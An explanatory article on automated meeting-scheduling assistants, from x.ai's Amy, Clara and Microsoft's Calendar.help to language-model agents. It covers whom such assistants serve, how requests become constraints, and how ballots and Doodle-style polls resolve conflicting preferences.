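# Automated meeting schedulers: how they have handled several people's conflicting wishes, from Amy and Clara to language-model agents

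## What scheduling assistants do and whom they answer to

An automated meeting scheduler is a program that arranges meetings by writing to the people who will attend. Someone asks it to set up a meeting, usually by copying it on an email, and the program proposes times, reads the replies and enters the agreed time in a calendar. Companies have offered such programs since 2014, at first as email assistants with human names and more recently as one function of general AI systems. Even in a decision this small, the people involved often want different things, so these products have left a long record of software acting for one member of a group.

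*Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017), an account of a scheduler built at Microsoft, gives a typical case. Bob emails Alice to ask whether they can meet sometime next week about some conference reviews, and says he is copying in Cal, the scheduler, to help find a time. That email is all Bob has to do. Cal uses his message, his calendar and the preferences he gave when he signed up to send Alice a list of times when he is free. Alice replies that one of them, Wednesday at 9, works. Cal puts the meeting in Bob's calendar and sends Alice an invitation that she can load into whichever calendar she uses. If she had turned down every time, Cal would have kept writing to her to find another.

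### The parties

Bob is the organizer, the person who wants the meeting and starts the request. Alice and anyone else he asks to attend are invitees. The list of times is called a ballot. Bob is also Cal's principal, the person it acts for and answers to, because he signed up for it, opened his calendar to it and can tell it what to do. Cal needs a reply from Alice, who did none of this, but it works for Bob. It is therefore a one-sided assistant, which has one principal and deals with other people on that principal's behalf. The arrangement copies that of a human assistant employed to manage a calendar, whom most people cannot afford, as Cranshaw and colleagues point out.

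A shared assistant would have every participant as a principal. A shared Cal would have asked Alice about her week before drawing up the ballot, and her dislike of early meetings would have counted alongside Bob's wishes. That dislike is a preference, a wish that makes some times better than others without ruling any out. A flight at 9 on Wednesday would be a hard constraint, a condition that the meeting time must satisfy. In the example, the ballot reflects Bob's constraints and preferences from the start, but Alice's only once she answers it.

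Although only Bob has an assistant, he cannot settle the time alone. Alice can refuse, ignore the email or propose another time, and the meeting will take an hour of her day as well as his. Cranshaw and colleagues therefore treat scheduling as a negotiation between people who may have conflicting commitments, incompatible calendar software and different time zones, and who may take days to reply. More participants make scheduling harder, since a time that suits two of them may be impossible for another.

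Most of the practical experience with these products is with one-to-one meetings, though, so they offer less evidence about groups. In the largest trial of Calendar.help, 84% of requests were for one-to-one meetings and 15% were for meetings of three or more people, up to a maximum of eleven. Recruiters arranging first calls with job candidates may have raised the one-to-one share.

Vendors usually say plainly whom the assistant serves. Clara Labs' *The AI Scheduling Assistant who Runs on Your Schedule and Your Rules* promises subscribers an assistant that carries out their preferences and "never substitutes her own judgment for yours".

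Clockwise, a calendar tool for teams, came closer to a shared assistant. According to Rebelo's *The 9 best AI scheduling assistants in 2025* (2025), when someone proposed a meeting, Clockwise estimated how much uninterrupted working time each attendee would lose at each possible time, and recommended the times that broke up the team's day least. It also moved flexible meetings for the same purpose. But its users were colleagues, whose shared employer could decide that everybody's focus time matters. Bob and Alice may have nobody who can decide that for them. The product also seems to be gone. According to Dupple's newsletter round-up *9 Best AI Scheduling Assistants in 2026 (Calendar on Autopilot)* (2026), Salesforce bought Clockwise, and customers could no longer use it from 27 March 2026.

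### Amy, Clara and Calendar.help

Dennis Mortensen, who counted 1,019 meetings arranged by email in 2012, founded x.ai in New York in 2014 with Alex Poon and Matt Casey. (The company has no connection with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.) Its assistant was called Amy Ingram or Andrew Ingram, and customers copied it into their emails much as Bob copied in Cal. In June 2015 a reporter tried it for MIT Technology Review's *Is Now a Good Time to Meet Your New Virtual Assistant?* (2015) and found that it handled basic logistics quite well but did nothing else. When the reporter asked Amy to remind a colleague to bring a laptop to a meeting it had already set up, the reply suggested asking the colleague directly. Mortensen had deliberately limited the assistant to one subject, hoping that software could handle such a narrow conversation, but admitted he wasn't sure the problem could be solved at all.

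Bizzabo, which sells software for running events, bought x.ai on 28 May 2021. destinationCRM's *Bizzabo Acquires x.ai* (2021) reported that Bizzabo wanted the scheduling engine so that people at conferences could book meetings with each other. A few months later x.ai's closing notice, *Scheduling Tool Will Be Sunset* (2021), told customers that the team would build scheduling into Bizzabo's platform and that the standalone service would end on 31 October 2021. In the notice the founder called the business healthy. Founders often say this when a service closes, but nothing in the notice suggests that x.ai closed because the assistant failed at its job.

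Clara began in 2014 with almost no software. According to USA Today's *Clara is applying to be your virtual personal assistant, no benefits required*, Maran Nelson and Michael Akilian emailed and scheduled by hand for their first customer, the founder of a data company, while they developed the program. They opened the service to the public in September 2015, with contractors ready to send a clarifying email when the software couldn't determine what kind of appointment someone meant. By the following summer, Clara cost between $199 and $499 a month and reportedly had hundreds of clients, including Airbnb and Stripe (Marinova, 2016, *First-Time Tech Founder On Starting a Company*).

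This design, in which paid workers do the steps that the software cannot do reliably, is called human in the loop, and Clara's makers advertised it for years. Clara Labs (2018) used the phrase to describe itself in a press release that September. In its entry in Zoom's app marketplace, the company credited its accuracy to machine intelligence and the judgement of an expert team. When TopFunnel, a recruiting-software company, bought Clara Labs, it argued in its announcement that there was a place for humans in the loop, "especially where there is a lot on the line".

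By 2026, however, Clara Labs' *AI Calendar Assistant* described a "rebuilt product" in which no human reviews anything at any stage. The company most likely dropped human review with that rebuild, and two sources from September 2025 help to date the change. Carly (2025), a competitor, listed Clara in a press release among the early assistants that had shut down after acquisitions, while Rebelo's round-up had Clara in beta, with no price yet. Together they suggest that Clara was shut down and later relaunched.

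The reason Clara Labs gives is confidentiality. Lawyers, accountants and financial advisers may have a duty to keep outsiders, including contractors who check scheduling threads, out of their clients' emails. Better technology must have mattered as well, since Clara Labs' *The Complete Guide to AI Scheduling Assistants in 2026* credits large language models with greatly improving automatic correspondence. Reviewers' wages were presumably a consideration too, though that is a guess.

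Clara Labs now writes that human review "was never part of the design". This is wrong about the service's history and can be true only of the rebuilt software. The company also advertises more than a million meetings over more than ten years, but people helped to arrange an unknown number of those, so the total is little evidence of how the automated version performs.

Microsoft's Calendar.help also started with human schedulers. In April 2015, before writing any software, its researchers gave eleven busy professionals an email assistant that was really six hired schedulers, to find out how people delegate. Later versions split each request between software and paid workers. From April to August 2016, 178 employees of a large technology company handed the system 1,894 meetings, of which 1,626 ended up on a calendar. That December Microsoft opened an invitation-only preview under the name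 of its digital assistant, Cortana, and Engadget's *Microsoft's Cortana bot can schedule meetings on your behalf* noted that employees might still step in when the software could not handle a request alone.

Practical 365's *Delegate Meeting Coordination to Cortana* recounts that the project then moved from Microsoft's research division to the group that makes Outlook. On 8 June 2021 it became a commercial product, Scheduler for Microsoft 365, still with some human intervention. It remained one-sided. Microsoft's *Scheduler* page says it arranged meetings with outsiders around the organizer's availability and asked the organizer when it needed guidance. Microsoft retired it on 1 September 2023. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Close Cortana Scheduler Service*, written a year before the closure, gives high cost and too few users as the likely reasons. That is an outsider's reading, but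 a plausible one for a service that needed paid staff to help with the scheduling.

All three services therefore depended on human labour in their early years. Cranshaw and colleagues group x.ai with Clara Labs in this respect. Reports from that period describe what software and hired workers achieved together.

### Booking links and polls

Most people who use software to set a meeting have used a simpler tool, such as a booking link or a poll. A booking link, such as those sold by the company Calendly, shows the organizer's free times, and the invitee picks one. In a poll, such as those on the website Doodle, the organizer lists several times, everyone marks the ones they could manage, and the organizer picks from the result. Neither tool has to interpret sentences, and people make all the choices.

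Cranshaw and colleagues note that polls can conflict with participants' social norms, and that shared calendars work only if people are willing to show their availability or use compatible systems. To support building an assistant that worked by email, they cite a survey in which 80% of information workers arranged meetings that way. Clara Labs argues that sending an important contact a scheduling link means asking them to do the administrative work. This is a sales argument, but a link does shift effort from the organizer to the invitee.

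An email assistant also leaves the choice to the invitee. Alice still picked Wednesday at 9, but Bob left Cal to decide which times to offer her, how to interpret an answer like "any time after 4pm", and what to try next if nothing fit. Each of these steps leaves the assistant room for discretion, while a booking link has very little.

The two kinds of product have been converging. Before it closed, x.ai offered personal booking links alongside its assistant. Calendly has moved in the opposite direction. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, lists an AI scheduling assistant named Callie, in beta, among Calendly's products in *Scheduling Folded Into AI Assistants*.

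### What calendar agents can do in late 2026

The newest products are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads messages, uses tools such as a calendar, and acts. Google's version is a "Help me schedule" button, added to Gmail in October 2025, which appears when Gemini, Google's AI model, detects that someone is trying to set a time. According to Google's *Gemini can now help you schedule time with others in Gmail*, Gemini suggests times based on the user's calendar and the email, the recipient picks one, and everyone automatically receives an invitation. This process resembles Cal's ballot, except that the user sends the options personally.

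The first release handled only two people. Google's *Use Help me schedule in Gmail* (2026) announced the extension to groups in March of that year. According to Google's help page *Suggest times to meet with Gemini in Gmail*, the list of suggested times now reflects the guests' availability as well as the user's, and the user reviews it before sending. Android Authority reports that in Google Calendar, Gemini compares attendees' calendars and working hours and can suggest a new time if several people decline. By September 2026, users could also ask for a meeting from other Google programs. One sample request in Google (2026), typed into a chat window, is to schedule time with a product team about a launch. Google says Gemini can also resolve calendar conflicts from there.

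Gemini can thus see far more about the invitees than Cal could, but it still acts on the user's request. An assistant that can check Alice's calendar to see when she is busy does not thereby have her as a principal.

Microsoft's current tools appear to do a similar job in Outlook. Sacra's *Howie owning the scheduling workflow* reports that Microsoft's and Google's built-in features can read a thread, check availability and draft an invitation, but leave the follow-up to the user. Google's September announcement suggests that this is already somewhat out of date for Gemini. Since 2025, the general-purpose assistants Claude, from Anthropic, and ChatGPT, from OpenAI, have also been able to consult a calendar that the user connects.

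Specialist companies sell the work that comes after the draft. Clara, at $80 a month for 30 meetings, follows up with people who do not reply and rebooks meetings that fall through. Two newcomers are Carly, which works over email and text message, and Howie, which still uses human staff. According to Sacra's *Howie Prioritizes Accuracy Over Speed*, one set of AI models handles the request, a second set reviews the result, and a round-the-clock team that includes former executive assistants takes over when confidence is low, so a reply can take 15 minutes or more. Clara and Howie have reached opposite conclusions about whether scheduling still needs human workers, and both sell to customers for whom a mistake has serious consequences.

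Some services also connect assistants to each other. In what Clara Labs calls the agent model, two people who use the same platform can let their agents negotiate directly, without emails. Alice would then have her own assistant, which would represent only her interests, as Bob's does for him.

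## Turning an email request into constraints

Bob's email to Alice gives the people, the subject and a rough period ("sometime next week"), but not the meeting's length or place. Before Cal can offer any times, it has to turn the email into conditions that a program can check: who has to be there, how long the meeting lasts, which days are possible and where it happens. It also has to decide which of these are hard constraints and which are preferences. If a mistake at this step gives Cal the wrong set of times to search, even a faultless search produces a bad ballot.

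Meeting requests often leave out details, as Bob's did. For *I Want It That Way* (2024), Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they arranged in one week, and to phrase each request as they would to a chat program. Of the 114 requests, 57% gave no length, 28% gave no time frame and 4% did not say who should attend. Calendars filled few of these gaps. The diarists' choices depended on things that no calendar showed, such as a child to collect, a colleague whose listed working hours were wrong, or whether a "busy" block was a real meeting or just someone keeping an afternoon free. When a detail is missing, an assistant can use a default (Bob gave Cal his usual meeting length when he signed up), guess, or ask, which takes another email.

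### Calendar.help's three tiers

Cranshaw and colleagues designed Calendar.help assuming that software would often fail to interpret such messages. They broke the common kinds of request into small questions, each with a fixed input and a fixed form of answer. For example, one question asked whether an email was about a new meeting or an existing one, and others asked for the meeting's length or the invitee's phone number.

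Each question went first to software, the lowest of three tiers. If the software had low confidence in its answer, or if nobody had yet automated that question, the system passed it to a worker who needed no scheduling expertise. This worker saw instructions, the email, and some options or boxes to fill in. An "I can't answer" button sent the request to the top tier, where an expert took over the whole case. The expert could read every message about the meeting and decide whether to write to someone, send the invitation, cancel or wait. Some cases also went to an expert because the negotiation had stalled, for instance when an invitee rejected every proposed time.

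This rule catches only the failures that the software or the worker notices, so it misses confident misreadings. But it let the service work from its first day while the team automated more of it. Answers already collected appeared in the expert's form, so the expert did not have to start the case over. The team also studied the cases that reached the experts. When it noticed that organizers often wanted the invitee's phone number on the invitation, it wrote a fixed routine to collect the number, which experts had been requesting by email. The team also used the workers' answers as training data.

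The paper reports that 82% of the requests in the 2016 deployment ended in a scheduled meeting, but its counts work out to 86%. Organizers cancelled the rest, typically because they were testing the service or were recruiters who had written to someone who may not have wanted a new job.

Although most requests were for one-to-one meetings, 61% needed an expert at some point. Those requests took an average of 19.3 minutes of paid work, compared with 2.6 minutes for the rest. Cranshaw and colleagues see this gap as support for splitting work into small tasks, but acknowledge that the requests that reached experts were probably harder to begin with. The same seven people did both the expert and non-expert work in these trials, so the labels describe the system's design better than its staff.

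Together, the averages imply nearly 13 minutes of paid work per request. One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes each time. If that is typical, the service took more human time than it saved organizers. It would then be worth running only if an organizer's time was worth three or four times as much as a worker's.

The deployed versions did little automatic reading of text, so the team later used the emails it had collected to test how much of this work software could have taken over. For requests, it used SUTime, a Stanford program that finds expressions of time, and added some simple rules. In a long thread, the method used only the latest email, and if that contained several times, it took the one closest to the word "Cal". It got the meeting's length right in 62% of 994 requests and the meeting's time right in 39%. One difficulty was that people copied Cal into existing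 conversations, which could mention several dates unrelated to the meeting.

Replies to ballots were easier, because the answer had to be somewhere among the times on offer. The team trained a classifier on replies that workers had already interpreted. It looked for the names of days and for words such as "first", "and" and "none", then judged each offered time separately as accepted or refused. It was right about 87.8% of individual times, but it got the whole reply exactly right in only 73.2% of cases. The second figure is the one that matters to Alice, since one misread option can book her into an hour she has just refused. (Always guessing the most common answer got 10.9% of whole replies right.)

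### Full automation or paid workers

x.ai aimed for full automation and Clara kept people in the loop, though in practice both used human labour. Cranshaw and colleagues note that very little was public about how such systems worked. There are no error rates to set side by side, and Calendar.help's figures are the best available guide to what each choice cost.

A company that relied on software alone had to accept errors. Software built to read these emails would presumably have done better than Microsoft's few rules, but it would have had to improve a lot on their 39%. A service whose software fell short had to ask more questions, book more wrong times or hire people without saying so.

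Microsoft's researchers paid their first schedulers at least $15 an hour. At that rate, a request that took 13 minutes cost about $3.20, before training and management. Clara's 2016 subscriptions could cover that for many meetings, but its current price of $2.67 a meeting would not. Human schedulers also brought some unplanned benefits. One Calendar.help worker, while handling a routine request, told a user about a typo in her email signature.

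Calendar.help's workers also read other people's email. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and those doing small tasks saw only what each question required, but an expert saw the entire exchange about a meeting. Cranshaw and colleagues acknowledge that someone writing to Cal never knew who, or what, would read the message. Their participants raised no privacy concerns, but they were organizers who had chosen the service. Alice had not chosen it, and her replies went to the same workers. Removing the workers solves only part of the privacy problem, because the vendor's computers still process her email.

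### From wishes to a constraint program

With language models, schedulers could read requests without a team of workers or a long list of rules. Lawless and colleagues built a prototype, MeetMate, in which a language model reads the request and an ordinary program searches for a meeting time. They used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but later systems work in much the same way.

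The organizer first fills in a form with the attendees, the length and the period, because the diaries had shown how often people leave these out. MeetMate suggests a time, and the organizer responds in ordinary language. For each message, the model chooses an action: add a constraint, delete one, change its priority, write back to the user or produce a new suggestion. Before adding a constraint, it checks whether the system has the necessary information. "Before I leave for vacation" fails this check until the organizer gives a date. If the wish passes, the model writes a short Python function that takes a possible meeting time and returns 1 if the time satisfies the wish and 0 otherwise.

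A solver then gives every possible time *t* a score:

score(*t*) = w1 × f1(*t*) + w2 × f2(*t*) + … + wn × fn(*t*)

Here f1 to fn are the functions and w1 to wn are their weights, set by the order of priority. The program picks the time with the highest score. A meeting has so few possible times that the program can try them all.

The model sets each priority partly from the wording. In one of the paper's examples, a wish worded with "need" gets top priority, while the same wish with "if possible" gets fourth. The solver treats even a hard constraint as a wish with a heavy weight, so if no time satisfies everything, it suggests one that violates at least one constraint. An invitee's attendance is ranked in the same list as the organizer's preference for afternoons, and the organizer can lower its priority. MeetMate has access to invitees' free and busy times, but it considers their preferences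 only if the organizer knows them and types them in.

To test the translation, Lawless and colleagues took wishes from the diaries and compared the model's functions with ones that software engineers had written. With GPT-4, 97.2% of the functions ran. Of the times those functions accepted, 95.8% satisfied the wish, and they accepted 94.0% of the times they should have. Both of these figures are averages over possible times, so a few functions could have been completely wrong. The check for missing information was weaker, at about 80%.

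When ten people tried MeetMate, the researchers counted 14 errors by the language model. A function meant to enforce "after 11am" accepted only times before 11. In another case, the model reversed a 24-hour limit. The participant could not see the code and came up with a reasonable but false explanation of what the system was doing.

### One sentence, several constraints

A further error came from the sentence "I want to meet in the afternoon". The model's function accepted any meeting that ended at noon or later. The user had meant one that started after 1pm. When another request mentioned the afternoon, the system took it to mean noon to 3pm. These readings give different answers for the same three one-hour slots:

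| Reading of "in the afternoon" | 11:00–12:00 | 12:15–1:15 | 3:30–4:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at noon or later (the model's code) | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Falls between noon and 3pm | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Starts after 1pm (the user's meaning) | rejected | rejected | accepted |

*LHAW* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, separates requests that have several valid readings from requests that lack necessary information. In scheduling, missing information is easier to catch, because a missing meeting length leaves a field empty, while an ambiguous word like "afternoon" fills its field and causes no error.

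"Want" is also ambiguous. The assistant could treat Bob's wish as a hard constraint and leave all mornings off the ballot, or treat it as a preference and keep a morning as a fallback. If it mistakes a preference for a constraint, it removes times that might have suited Alice before she has seen any.

One solution is to use the verb to judge how firm a request is. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) borrows a ranking from linguistics: obligation ("must") marks a requirement, intention comes next, and desire ("want") marks the weakest preference. By this ranking, Bob's afternoon is a weak preference. The scheme is sensible, but it fails when people politely phrase a requirement as a desire. Someone with a flight to catch may well write "I'd love to avoid Friday".

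*U-Define* (2026) has users label each constraint as hard or soft. A language model translates the hard ones into formal logic, which the system then turns back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. That step would probably have exposed the mistake "ends at noon or later". The process would take Bob a fair amount of effort, though, and it would be hard to ask the same of Alice, who never signed up to use the scheduler.

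### How well models do this now

Models now translate facts into constraints very well when the facts are clearly organized. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 100 scheduling problems that listed each person's commitments, and had it write programs to find a time. The programs gave a correct answer for 93 problems. The count rose to 97 with one version of a warning not to work out the answer before writing the program, and to 99 with another. The model attempted each problem only once per version of the prompt, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

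In an earlier paper from the same group, *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of faulty programs by hand and found that most of the semantic errors were incorrectly written constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. The model could often repair a program that crashed or found no solution, but a program with a wrong constraint runs normally and returns a believable time.

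That paper also weakens the case for using a solver. In 15 of 24 pairings of model and problem type, the model did better answering directly than using a solver. Goel and colleagues found the opposite on 355 problems that mixed requirements with preferences, mostly about travel and nurses' rosters. Direct answers were right 52.7% of the time, ordinary solver programs 83.7%, and programs built through the team's own formal grammar 88.5%. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) also reports large gains from giving weighted preferences to a solver. The most likely explanation is the size of the search. A roster has an enormous number of possible arrangements, and direct answers got none of the 15 rosters right. But a strong model can check one week of half-hour slots without a solver. For a single meeting, the solver's main advantage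 may be that someone can inspect the constraints.

Real requests are less orderly than these problems, which can make them harder for models to schedule. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) reworded industrial and timetabling problems without changing their content, and the thirteen models they tested then produced fewer valid schedules. Of the changes they tested separately, shuffling the order of the constraints had the clearest effect. Many of the problems had hundreds of constraints and the models had no tools, so the failure rates do not apply to meetings.

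The language of a request can also affect whether an assistant carries it out. Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues (2025), in *ScheduleMe*, gave a calendar assistant 20 commands in each of six languages. It carried out all 20 in English, 18 in French and 13 in Chinese. The test was tiny and used GPT-4o mini, a small model even then, but the result matters here because an invitee may well reply in a language the organizer did not use.

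A scheduler also has to ask for details that a request leaves out. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, tested calendar requests that lacked up to four necessary details, or gave them in an unusable form such as "Jack's usual slot". When a single prompt left IBM's small Granite model to choose between asking and booking, it succeeded every time with one detail missing, though it usually tried to book first. With all four missing, it succeeded in 10% of runs. With a separate check that blocked booking until every detail was present, the system succeeded in every run, however many details were missing.

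Larger models differ widely in how often they ask for missing information. On office tasks with information missing, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026). Newer models have since replaced all three. Differences that large probably came more from how each company trained its model to behave than from how well the model understood the request.

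None of these tests uses a real email thread with old dates and a partly withdrawn offer, the kind of input on which Microsoft's rules failed in 2016. Today's models almost certainly find the right time in such threads far more than 39% of the time. But Howie still brings in staff under the same rule that Calendar.help used to escalate questions from its lowest tier.

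## Choosing a time when people's constraints clash

After a scheduler has interpreted a request, it has to choose a time, and a time that suits one person often doesn't suit another. It can ask the invitees to choose among times when the organizer is free, poll everybody on the times they could manage, or, if it can read everybody's calendar, search all the calendars together. The same people may meet at different times depending on which procedure they use.

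In this invented example, Ana is the organizer, and Ben and Cho are invitees. All three rate five possible meeting times from 0 to 10, where 10 is ideal.

| Time | Ana | Ben | Cho | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 9 | impossible | 7 | – |
| Tuesday 9:00 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Wednesday 11:00 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| Thursday 14:00 | 6 (busy, but could move) | 8 | 9 | 23, or 20 after the cost of moving |

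Ana has another appointment on Thursday at 14:00. She could move it at a displacement cost of 3. The displacement cost measures how much it hurts someone to move an existing commitment.

### A ballot of the organizer's free times

An assistant can draw up a ballot using only Ana's calendar and some idea of what she likes. Her three best free times are Monday 10:00, Tuesday 9:00 and Tuesday 15:00, so the assistant sends those to Ben and Cho. Ben can make only the two Tuesday times, and Cho can make all three. The assistant works for Ana, so it books the Tuesday time she prefers, 9:00. The total for that time is 12, the lowest for any time all three people can attend.

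In effect, this procedure finds the organizer's favourite among the times that nobody refuses. Wednesday 11:00, which has the highest total without moving anything, was left off the ballot because Ana gave it a 2. This made little difference to the group, because Tuesday 15:00 was on the ballot and its total is only one point lower. Most of the loss came afterwards, when the assistant treated two acceptable times as equally good for the invitees and let Ana's preference decide. If it had asked Ben and Cho which Tuesday time they preferred, both would have said 15:00.

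This problem is smaller with a single invitee. In the Calendar.help example, Alice named the time she wanted. With several invitees, the assistant has more discretion, because it has to collect all the times each person could manage and then choose one. Most products adopted the ballot anyway, partly because it requires access to only one calendar.

### Why ballots stall in large groups

A ballot can also fail to produce a time. Sen and Durfee (1994), in *Adaptive surrogate agents*, calculated how many rounds of messages it takes to find one. In their model, each person has a scheduling program. The host's program proposes one or more times, the invitees' programs reply, and the host's program proposes again until a time suits everyone.

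They worked through cases with a host, two invitees and a two-hour meeting. Each calendar had ten blocks of five hours, so the meeting could start at four possible times in each block. In one case, the host had three of these times free in every block, one invitee had one free, and the other had two. A time that the host proposed therefore had a 1/4 × 2/4 = 1/8 chance of suiting both invitees. Finding a time took an average of 6.7 rounds when the host proposed one time per round, earliest first, and 2.6 rounds when the host proposed three at once.

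Swapping the calendars so that the host was the busiest of the three made scheduling much easier. The host now had one free time per block and the invitees had two and three, which gave each proposal a 3/8 chance of success. The averages fell to 2.6 rounds with one time per proposal and 1.3 with three. A busy host wastes fewer proposals because the host's own calendar already rules out most of the times that would have failed.

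Another method was to ask first how full each part of everyone's calendar was, then start with the part where a common time was most likely. In one case where an invitee's early days were nearly full, this took 2.2 rounds, compared with 10.7 when proposing one time per round and 3.8 when proposing three. But it revealed more about people's calendars, and when calendars were evenly filled, the extra round of questions could outweigh any savings.

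Sen and Durfee found no combination of methods that was best in all conditions, so they wanted programs to switch between them. In their analysis, counter-offers from invitees saved the most rounds when the host was much freer than the busiest invitee. In Ana's case, a counter-offer from Ben would have put Wednesday 11:00 up for discussion. Programs also had to decide whether to hold a proposed time until everyone had answered. Holding it blocks other meetings from a slot that may go unused, but leaving it open risks losing the slot before everyone has accepted. Sen and Durfee advised holding a time, with some exceptions, when the proposal was likely to succeed.

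Their results measure how fast people reach agreement but not how much they like the time. *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling* (Crawford and Veloso, 2004), a later review of this work, points out that the share of meetings successfully scheduled and people's satisfaction with their schedules are equally valid measures.

The same kind of arithmetic shows why group size matters so much. Suppose each invitee is free at a fraction *p* of the organizer's times, independently of the others. The chance that one time suits all *n* invitees is *p*ⁿ, and the chance that a ballot of *k* times contains at least one that works is

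1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ

If each invitee is free half the time and the ballot lists three times, the chance that at least one time suits everyone is 88% with one invitee, 58% with two, 9% with five and 0.3% with ten. Real groups do better, because colleagues keep similar hours and people rearrange things for a meeting they care about, but a ballot can still easily fail with a larger group.

Of the Calendar.help requests that needed an expert, 27% did so at least partly because no proposed time suited everyone, even though most of the service's meetings had only one invitee. The service's assistant, Cal, wrote to each invitee separately to spare people unnecessary email. Cranshaw and colleagues acknowledge that, with many invitees, Cal sometimes had difficulty settling on a time without sharing calendar information among them. They suggest that a shared poll may work better for such meetings, since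 people sometimes change their constraints when they learn about other people's. An invitee who is asked separately doesn't know that nine others can make Tuesday, and so has little reason to move another appointment.

### Polls, and how seeing the answers changes them

A poll needs only a list of times and an answer from each person, not their calendars. Choosing the time with the most votes maximizes the number of people who said they could come. Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015), in *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, treat such a poll as approval voting, in which each voter may vote for as many options as they like.

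A yes vote doesn't show how convenient a time is, and people differ in how much inconvenience they will accept before they stop voting yes. Suppose Ana lists the four times when she is free, and all three people vote by the same standard:

| Each person marks | Monday 10:00 | Tuesday 9:00 | Tuesday 15:00 | Wednesday 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time they could attend | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Times they score 5 or more | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
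| Times they score 7 or more | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If everyone is generous, three times tie, and Ana can break the tie in favour of Tuesday 9:00, as with the ballot. Their generosity removes the information that would have protected Ben and Cho from a 9:00 meeting. If people are moderately choosy, Tuesday 15:00 wins outright. If they are very choosy, Monday ties with Wednesday, and Ana may choose a time that Ben can't attend.

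Zou and colleagues studied how people vote in polls that Americans created on Doodle between July and September 2011. They compared 345,297 open polls, in which people could see earlier answers, with 7,390 hidden polls, in which they couldn't. On average, people said yes to 53% of the proposed times in open polls and 39% in hidden ones. The difference remained after they controlled for the number of participants and proposed times.

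The additional votes went to the most and least popular times. In polls with at least eleven respondents, the researchers looked at how the eleventh person voted on each time, given the ten earlier votes. People in open polls were more likely to accept times that nearly everyone had accepted. They were also more likely to accept times that almost nobody had accepted, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They were no more likely to accept times with middling support.

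Individual voters showed the same pattern. Among people who had accepted a time with ten out of ten earlier votes, 20% of those in open polls also accepted a time with only one earlier vote, compared with 9% in hidden polls. But only 51% of those in open polls accepted a time with five earlier votes, compared with 66% in hidden polls.

The researchers attribute this to people's wish to look cooperative. Everyone can see who gave which answers, so marking many time slots as acceptable makes a good impression. Marking an inconvenient slot is risky because it may be chosen, so the safe way to look flexible is to mark slots that have no chance. In their model, people accept all their favourite slots, and accept a merely tolerable one only if it is already very popular or very unpopular.

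Two older explanations fit the votes less well. The first, that people are too lazy to check unlikely times, predicted that unpopular times would lose votes in open polls. The second, that voters strategically compare each time with the current leader, predicted extra votes for times with middling support too. The new model reproduced the observed pattern in simulations, but the researchers devised it after seeing the data and set its average level of generosity to match the real polls. It is a plausible account of the voters' motives, but the study has no direct evidence of them.

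The comparison also assumes that open and hidden polls were for similar events. Only about 2% of the polls were hidden, and people who choose to hide answers may be arranging something unusual. That could explain part of the gap between 53% and 39%, but it less easily explains why there were extra votes at both extremes and none in the middle.

Seeing other people's answers can help a group agree. Suppose Ana and Ben have marked the times they score 5 or more, and Cho plans to mark only times scoring at least 7. In a hidden poll, Cho marks Monday and Wednesday, which leaves Monday, Tuesday 15:00 and Wednesday tied with two votes each. In an open poll, Cho sees that Ana and Ben have both marked Tuesday 15:00, decides that a 6 is good enough, and gives it a third vote. However, if several people mark the same unpopular time to look cooperative, it could collect enough votes to be chosen.

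Scheduling norms vary between countries. *Doodle around the world*, by Reinecke, Nguyen and colleagues, examined more than 1.5 million polls from 211 countries and found strong correlations between national culture and how people schedule. Zou and colleagues, who studied only American polls because of these differences, report that the earlier research found more coordination in open polls in collectivist countries.

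### Togedule's shrinking polls

In the American data, later respondents accepted fewer times in both kinds of poll, perhaps because busy people answer late or because calendars fill up. Romero, Reinecke and Robert (2017), in *The Influence of Early Respondents*, found that the first people to answer can set off a cascade that narrows the options for everyone after them.

Song, Ashktorab and Malone (2025) built *Togedule*, a scheduling tool that works out which times are still promising and shows later respondents a shorter list. They built it after noticing, in a preliminary study with ten people, that attendees who saw a long list of times often marked only the ones that looked popular. Those attendees sometimes skipped a time that later proved to be the best.

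After each reply, the program counts how many people can attend at each time. It gives GPT-4 the number of replies and the times with the highest and second-highest counts, and GPT-4 returns a rating from 1 to 4 that determines which times the next person sees. At 4, the person sees the full calendar, and at 3, the calendar without the days or hours that have little support. At 2, the person gets a short poll of the times with the two highest counts, and at 1, only those with the highest count. GPT-4 chose the full calendar when one of ten people had replied, and the times with the two highest counts when five had replied and three times were tied for the lead. People who get a short poll can ask to see more times, and everyone can answer "maybe" as well as yes or no.

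Song and colleagues considered using a fixed formula to make these choices, but thought it more interesting to see how a language model would do. A formula could probably have made them, so the model's age matters less here than it does for reading emails.

Organizers can label each person as essential, optional or not coming, and the tool recommends several possible meeting times. Some recommendations give more weight to "maybe" answers, and some put essential people ahead of total attendance. The organizer makes the final decision.

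Song and colleagues tested the two sides of the tool separately, comparing each with written messages and an ordinary shared calendar. In the first test, 48 people in groups of six or ten received invented schedules and reported when they were free. Togedule took them about as long as the other methods. They reported less mental load with Togedule than with written messages. The difference from the shared calendar was not statistically significant, although the paper's introduction claims an improvement there too. Of the participants, 23 preferred Togedule, 17 the calendar and 8 written messages.

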